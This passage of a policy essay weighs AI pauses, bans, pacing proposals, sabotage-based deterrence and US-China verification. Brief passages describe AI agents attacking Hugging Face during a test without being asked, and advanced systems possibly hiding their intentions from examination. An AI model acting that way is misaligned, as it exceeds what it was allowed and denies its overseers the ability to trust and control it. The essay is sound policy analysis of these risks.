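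Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much more they learn from stronger models. Let *v* be the value of a month with improving models, compared with 1 for a month with frozen ones, and let *c* be the number of months that catching up takes. The ban gives researchers more in total if:

24 + *c* × *v* > 24 × *v*, or *v* < 24 ÷ (24 − *c*)

If catching up takes six months, the ban helps only if a month with improving models is worth less than 1.33 times as much as a month with frozen models. The threshold rises to 2 if catching up takes a year and to 4 if it takes 18 months. If progress resumes at the old rate, the ban always helps.

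Critics have a good case against a short ban followed by a rapid catch-up in AI capabilities, since most researchers would probably say they learn at least a third more from newer models than from older ones. AI Impacts agrees that time is especially valuable shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have stronger systems to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. A more gradual rise in capabilities also gives regulators and auditors practice on weaker systems.

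The argument is much weaker against a long ban. When a ten-year ban ended, developers might reach the dangerous level almost immediately, leaving researchers no time to study the models in between. But researchers would already have had 120 months to study frozen models, so the ban would leave them worse off only if they would have learned more than five times as much per month from improving ones. For a thirty-year ban, they would need to have learned more than 15 times as much per month.

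Belrose might well accept a figure that high. She argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and their theories achieved little and sometimes misled the field. She expected a pause to bring another such period. The comparison is less apt for a ban adopted now, because researchers would have the models of 2026, which carry out long tasks, write most of the leading companies' code and sometimes behave badly in ways that nobody has fully explained. Researchers would have enough to study for some time, though each extra year would presumably be less valuable.

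*Against “argument from overhang risk”* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. People who worry about overhangs usually expect the last stage before superintelligence to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. An overhang would then deprive researchers of much time only if developers used it up within months, which the essay presents as doubtful. The essay also says that critics often conflate the claim that an overhang might make a pause less useful than it first appears with the claim that it might make a pause worse than doing nothing. It argues that anyone who makes the second claim should have to show why an indirect effect of the pause would outweigh the direct one.

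A small overhang could do great harm if the ban began when AI was just short of automating its own improvement. A modest gain in chips or methods might then be enough to make that automation possible. A government that waits for a frightening event before it acts is fairly likely to impose its ban at that stage.

### How a ban might end

An overhang is dangerous only if developers can use it suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways that might happen. The ban could expire on a fixed date, or a condition for lifting it could be met. A government could repeal it after a change of opinion or alarm about a foreign rival, or a court could strike it down. The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would end when its conditions on safety and public support were met. If officials announced this and removed every limit on a single day, they would release whatever overhang had built up. They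 could instead approve one system at a time.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied how much compute past innovations needed) argued in the 2023 debate that the overhang might stop governments from lifting a ban. Everyone could see the jump coming, and it would grow with every year of delay. Governments might therefore extend a temporary ban repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. He also doubted that anyone could prove an advanced system safe within decades, because it might hide its intentions even from close examination. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

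Some moratoriums have ended quickly, as Matthew Barnett acknowledged, including the one on certain virus experiments that the United States began in 2014. Others became permanent, such as the moratorium on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which began in 1958 and became part of a treaty in 1963. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, adds that governments seldom remove restrictions completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Biologists still work under tighter rules than they did before the halt. Heninger also cites a study of American state referendums that passed or failed by small margins, in which about 40% of the policies adopted were still in force a century later.

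If Matthew Barnett is right, the jump becomes less likely, because governments that fear it will keep the limits or relax them slowly. It is hard to argue that a ban will both last forever and end overnight, unless governments try to keep it and fail. Support for a treaty might erode over many years, while the stock of chips grew, until a war or a rival's breakthrough ended the treaty within weeks. A government in that situation would probably tell its developers to hurry.

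The exit rules in the Scher draft, which include 12 months' notice, would work well for an orderly departure, but a government that left because it thought a rival was about to win would have little reason to follow them.

### How far demand for AI drives chip production

The first two rows of the table differ only in what chip buyers do, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, open models, scientific software and other services. Most of these uses would stay legal under a ban, and the leading developers would still need chips to run their existing models.

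Buyers also want more chips than they can get. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that five large American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on their expansion. During such a shortage, demand can fall some way before factories make fewer chips. This supports the critics' argument, at least for the first year or two.

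But much of the spending is a bet on models that do not exist yet. Since 2023, demand for AI has transformed the chip industry and even led companies to restart closed nuclear power plants. A law that forbade better models would very likely reduce that investment. Epoch AI also doubts that the present growth can last. If the leading developers come to dominate the market, annual spending, already close to $1 trillion, would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year. So the stock would probably grow by less than 6.25 times in two years, even without a cap. Flat spending seems a more reasonable guess, and spending might well fall during a long ban.

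Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the largest data centres can take two to five, so projects already under way when a ban began would keep adding capacity for some time. After a ban long enough for the industry to shrink, developers would have to wait years for new factories. A shorter ban might therefore leave a larger overhang, relative to the delay it achieved, than a longer one that investors expected to hold.

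### Heninger's search for precedents

If overhangs are common, other technologies should have them. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of how particular technologies improved and a database with 135 entries on costs and production. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back towards the old trend. Some important input had to keep improving during the pause, as chips would during a ban on AI. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

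The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. It hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, at first because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during this period, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before they had quite returned to the earlier trend. Heninger notes that few people were trying to break the record. If land speed had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car much earlier.

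Other cases only looked similar:

- The capacity of optical cables stalled and then leapt back to its trend, but the cause was technical. The next generation of cables needed three new components to work together, where earlier ones had usually needed one.
- Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.
- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. Heninger could not find comparable prices for the years before and after. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

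He concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He also gave the example of nuclear reactors, which were becoming steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would cut costs tenfold, but under the overhang model they should expect costs to fall by a factor of about a million.

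Among several objections from readers, one proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of an overhang. The treaty largely stopped the construction of battleships until its limits lapsed in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in those years, and between 1940 and 1945 the US Navy's total tonnage grew nearly sixfold, with aircraft carriers at its centre. Heninger checked and found something like an overhang in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in any other great power's. A naval historian persuaded him that the data were too poor to use because they were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The war is also enough to explain the American growth, since the United States would have built a huge fleet to fight Japan with or without the treaty.

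Another reader objected that AI, unlike aeroplanes, may design its own successors. Others thought the history of AI was a better guide, because researchers have often set new records soon after better hardware let them try larger versions of known ideas. These are good reasons to expect AI to recover faster than most technologies.

A more basic problem is that the search contained very few real tests. Most of the several hundred graphs could not show whether progress catches up after a ban, because the technology had never been banned or interrupted from outside. Only a handful of the cases Heninger describes come close to testing this. Land speed records partly caught up, alcohol has no usable price data, a war distorts the naval figures, and nuclear regulation never ended. The search is therefore good evidence that overhangs are rare, but they are rare partly because governments rarely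 stop a technology and then allow it again. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did.

### Capping chips and lifting the ban in steps

Advocates can reply that a government which foresees an overhang can prevent it. AI Impacts recommends that governments raise a ceiling on training gradually or require each run to pass a safety audit, so that the limit is never lifted all at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research but allows supervised chip production. By the table's figures, a two-year ban of that kind would store up at most about nine months of progress, half as much as a limit on training alone.

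These replies work on paper, and together they would nearly eliminate the overhang. But each of them gives inspectors more to do.

If governments replaced a ban with a gradually rising ceiling on training compute, they would still need inspectors after the ban had officially ended. Suppose the stock of chips has grown 6.25-fold during a two-year ban and continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, while governments let the largest training run double every six months. The ceiling would rise fourfold a year, only 1.6 times as fast as the stock, so it would take about four years to catch up. During that time, developers would have both the chips and a strong motive to exceed the limit. Governments would also have to control the methods used in each run, because a ceiling in FLOP would not stop developers from applying two years of new ideas at once.

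A cap on chips avoids most of that delay, but officials would have to limit what factories make as well as track where it goes. This would restrict the supply for medicine, science and ordinary business to prevent something that might happen years later. The cap would also be hard to define. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If officials counted only raw computing power, owners could replace old chips with new ones of the same rating and run many more agents, so the rules would also have to cover memory and other features of chip design.

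Slowing improvements in methods means restricting research and monitoring laboratories. A short ban could perhaps avoid this and accept a jump of some months' progress when it was lifted. A ban lasting decades would soon have to limit growth in both chips and methods. Even if the stock of chips grew only 1.3-fold a year, it would be about 190 times as large after twenty years, before counting any improvement in methods.

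## Slowing development without a ban

Many people alarmed by the pace of AI think a ban would be too hard to enforce, or not worth its drawbacks. Some want to slow development while keeping it legal. Others would leave each state free to build what it likes, but expect its rivals to sabotage any project that goes too far. Both approaches avoid some of the objections to a ban, mostly because they are less ambitious.

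### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic thought AI might eventually design its own successors, and said it would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. According to Scientific American, Anthropic gave few specifics. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, and that agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles could serve as a loose model.

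In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Those inspectors could count missiles, but inspectors checking whether an AI laboratory has slowed down would have to measure its rate of progress, which is harder. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

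Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine. His doubt is reasonable, because a conditional offer requires nothing of the company until somebody accepts it.

The next month, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that had 1,386 signatures by September. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

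### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

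He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
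3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument uses the critics' point about overhangs to support a later delay. If researchers learn most from strong models, a delay is worth more once those models exist.

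In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. They could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models for an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Governments could also block training runs. Parekh (2026) describes the result as close to a licence to train in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

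Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. His concern about authoritarian states counts against pausing alone, but much less against a pause that China also observes and that both sides can check. His other two reasons would count against even a perfectly verified pause. The November essay is therefore less favourable to pausing than Anthropic's June statement.

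Dario Amodei would keep American export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He tells people who worry about losing the race that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### How much time this would buy

Anthropic has started with small versions of these measures. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

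In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November, which is a very small overhang.

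Waiting periods slow development more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. The table compares these estimates with Lifland's medians.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
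|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Between the two waiting periods that Gould and Bostock tested, each extra day of waiting added about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a company would have to wait about six months after training each model to gain one of Amodei's two extra years, and about a year to gain both. These results come from one model of AI progress with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that his legal proposal falls well short of his goal, at least with the waiting period he suggests starting with.

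Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car.

### Whether slowing down avoids the objections

A milder form of the political objection remains. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed the rules.

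The charge does not fit the waiting period very well, since that rule mostly restrains whoever has the best model. It fits the testing requirements better, because a company that already pays for risk reports and gives evaluators access would find those requirements easier to meet than a new competitor would.

Patel's worry about vague rules also applies to the power to block training. In September Amodei considered two ways of pacing frontier development: limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. But it requires officials to judge which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland would rather limit compute,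 and doubts that governments can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature. In this respect, Amodei's proposal gives officials more discretion than a ban on training runs above a fixed number of FLOP.

A slowdown would require monitoring fewer people than a ban would, but in more detail. An inspector enforcing a FLOP limit needs to know what the chips are doing, while an evaluator enforcing a waiting period needs to know which model each team is using and what for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could read the messages, work logs and code of each other's leading companies and question their staff. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors could use existing systems. The inspections could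 be unpleasant for several thousand employees but would not affect small university groups.

The inspectors would also see trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these fairly easily anyway. That may be true, but companies would still want their secrets to be hard for rivals to get.

Slowing development gives people less reason to hide their work than a ban does. Frontier research stays legal, so experts need not emigrate, and a company that secretly breaks a required 60-day wait gains a few weeks at most. But a law that binds only American companies leaves foreign ones free to continue. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a law would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This helps only until China catches up.

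Making each model wait 90 days nearly eliminates the overhang, because the waiting model is at most about three months ahead of the one researchers are using. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a ban, as assumed earlier, three months of growth makes about a twofold difference. A two-year ban that didn't restrict chip production or research would create a 56-fold difference, since there would be 6.25 times as many chips and better methods would make each one nine times as effective. Blocking models above a certain ability could create an even larger difference, depending on how long the block lasted.

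### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it. They argue that even a treaty would be ineffective without verification, because each side would continue development for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

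The reasoning starts from a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The state therefore has good reason to wreck the project in either case, and a rival that expects this should not try in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks:

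1. Spies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal models, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks destroy those buildings.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already, and that states need only recognise it. That would take no inspectorate or long negotiations, but intelligence agencies would still have to find out what rivals are building. Unlike inspectors, who visit agreed sites under agreed rules and with the host's knowledge, spies work in secret and without agreed limits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that at most companies spies would need only an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program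 Slack. The warrants, published rulings and expiry dates that might restrain a ban's enforcers would not protect a foreign scientist. States already spy on each other's laboratories, so the plan may not add much surveillance, but it would make peace depend on that spying.

The plan may also end up involving inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. They also imagine AI systems that check a rival's code on site and report only whether it follows the rules.

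A state that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This argument is convincing for the largest projects, but a few hundred chips would be about as hard for spies to find as for inspectors.

Deterrence also needs a clear line, and it is hard to see where to draw it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most dangerous step is AI research that runs entirely without people. But Amodei describes using AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum, with mundane work such as writing data-filtering code at one end. Two governments could easily disagree about when a rival had gone too far.

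Another weakness of secret sabotage is that victims can confuse it with ordinary faults. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many attacks, but a victim that blames a software bug learns nothing about the attacker's resolve. Mistaking a fault for an attack is probably worse. Faults often interrupt large training runs, as Meta found with Llama 3, and a nervous government could take a series of them for sabotage.

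There would be little overhang while deterrence held, since companies could keep using their chips and improving their models below the threshold. But if one state found a way to protect its data centres, it could use all its chips to race to superintelligence, and its rivals would know this. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, though this agreement would also need to be verified.

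### The bargain between the United States and China

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries will probably need a deal. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that they could reach one without trusting each other if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each country would still need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

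In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to bring about a mutual deal.

The payoffs from the earlier example of cheating show how such a threat could work. Winning the race is worth 10, a rival's victory costs 20 and a catastrophe costs 100. Suppose that China sees a 5% risk of catastrophe in a race and gives itself a 20% chance of winning. Racing is then worth:

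0.95 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20) − 0.05 × 100 = −18.3

A deal that made China second for good but cut the risk to 1% would be worth 0.99 × (−20) − 0.01 × 100 = −20.8 to China, less than racing, so it would refuse. If throttling reduced China's chance of winning to 5%, racing would be worth −22.6 and it would accept. In this example, the threat of throttling is enough once China puts its chance of winning below about 11%.

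Either of two other changes would produce the same result. If the deal shared enough of the benefits to cut China's loss from coming second from 20 to 10, the deal would be worth −10.9 to China, and no threat would be necessary. If China put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 30%, racing would be worth −39.8, and China would accept even the worse deal.

Slowing development could also weaken the verification a deal needs. The obvious way to slow it is to restrict chips, which encourages smuggling and pushes China to make more of its own. Both would make sales records less useful to inspectors. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with these controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between.

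A threat may also confirm the suspicion of many in Beijing that the United States wants to contain China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quotes experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to do so (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Lifland would instead have the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China raced ahead anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

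The United States and China have moved more slowly than any of these proposals call for. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident or a suspected attack, but it doesn't let either side check what AI systems the other is training.

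The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, since counting chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The leaders did not announce an agreement on inspections, chip counts or limits on training at either meeting.

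The dialogue could still prepare for one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to draft guidelines for rapid capability gains and prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It cautions that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others.

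### Tools that only a ban needs

Much of the monitoring is common to all these proposals. The table shows what each would normally use.

| Tool | Slowing known developers | Deterrence by sabotage | Lasting global ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders working inside leading laboratories | Yes | Only if threats lead to inspections | Yes |
| Access to developers' messages, code and logs | Yes, openly | Yes, by spying | Yes, to enforce limits on research |
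| Counting chips and tracing sales | For a deal with China | Yes, partly to keep chips from terrorists | Yes |
| Searching for hidden data centres | For a deal with China | Yes | Yes |
| Registering clusters above 16 H100s | No | No | Yes, in the Scher draft |
| Restricting what outside researchers study or publish | No | No | Probably, if it lasts for decades |

Someone who opposes a ban because inspectors would enter data centres should therefore also oppose a verified slowdown with China. The measures in the last two rows, however, extend enforcement to universities, small companies and independent scientists, and a government can avoid them by slowing only the largest developers.

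A slowdown limited to companies with very large clusters can avoid these problems only for a while, however. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, work that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about 11,000 after two years, 400 after five and two after ten.
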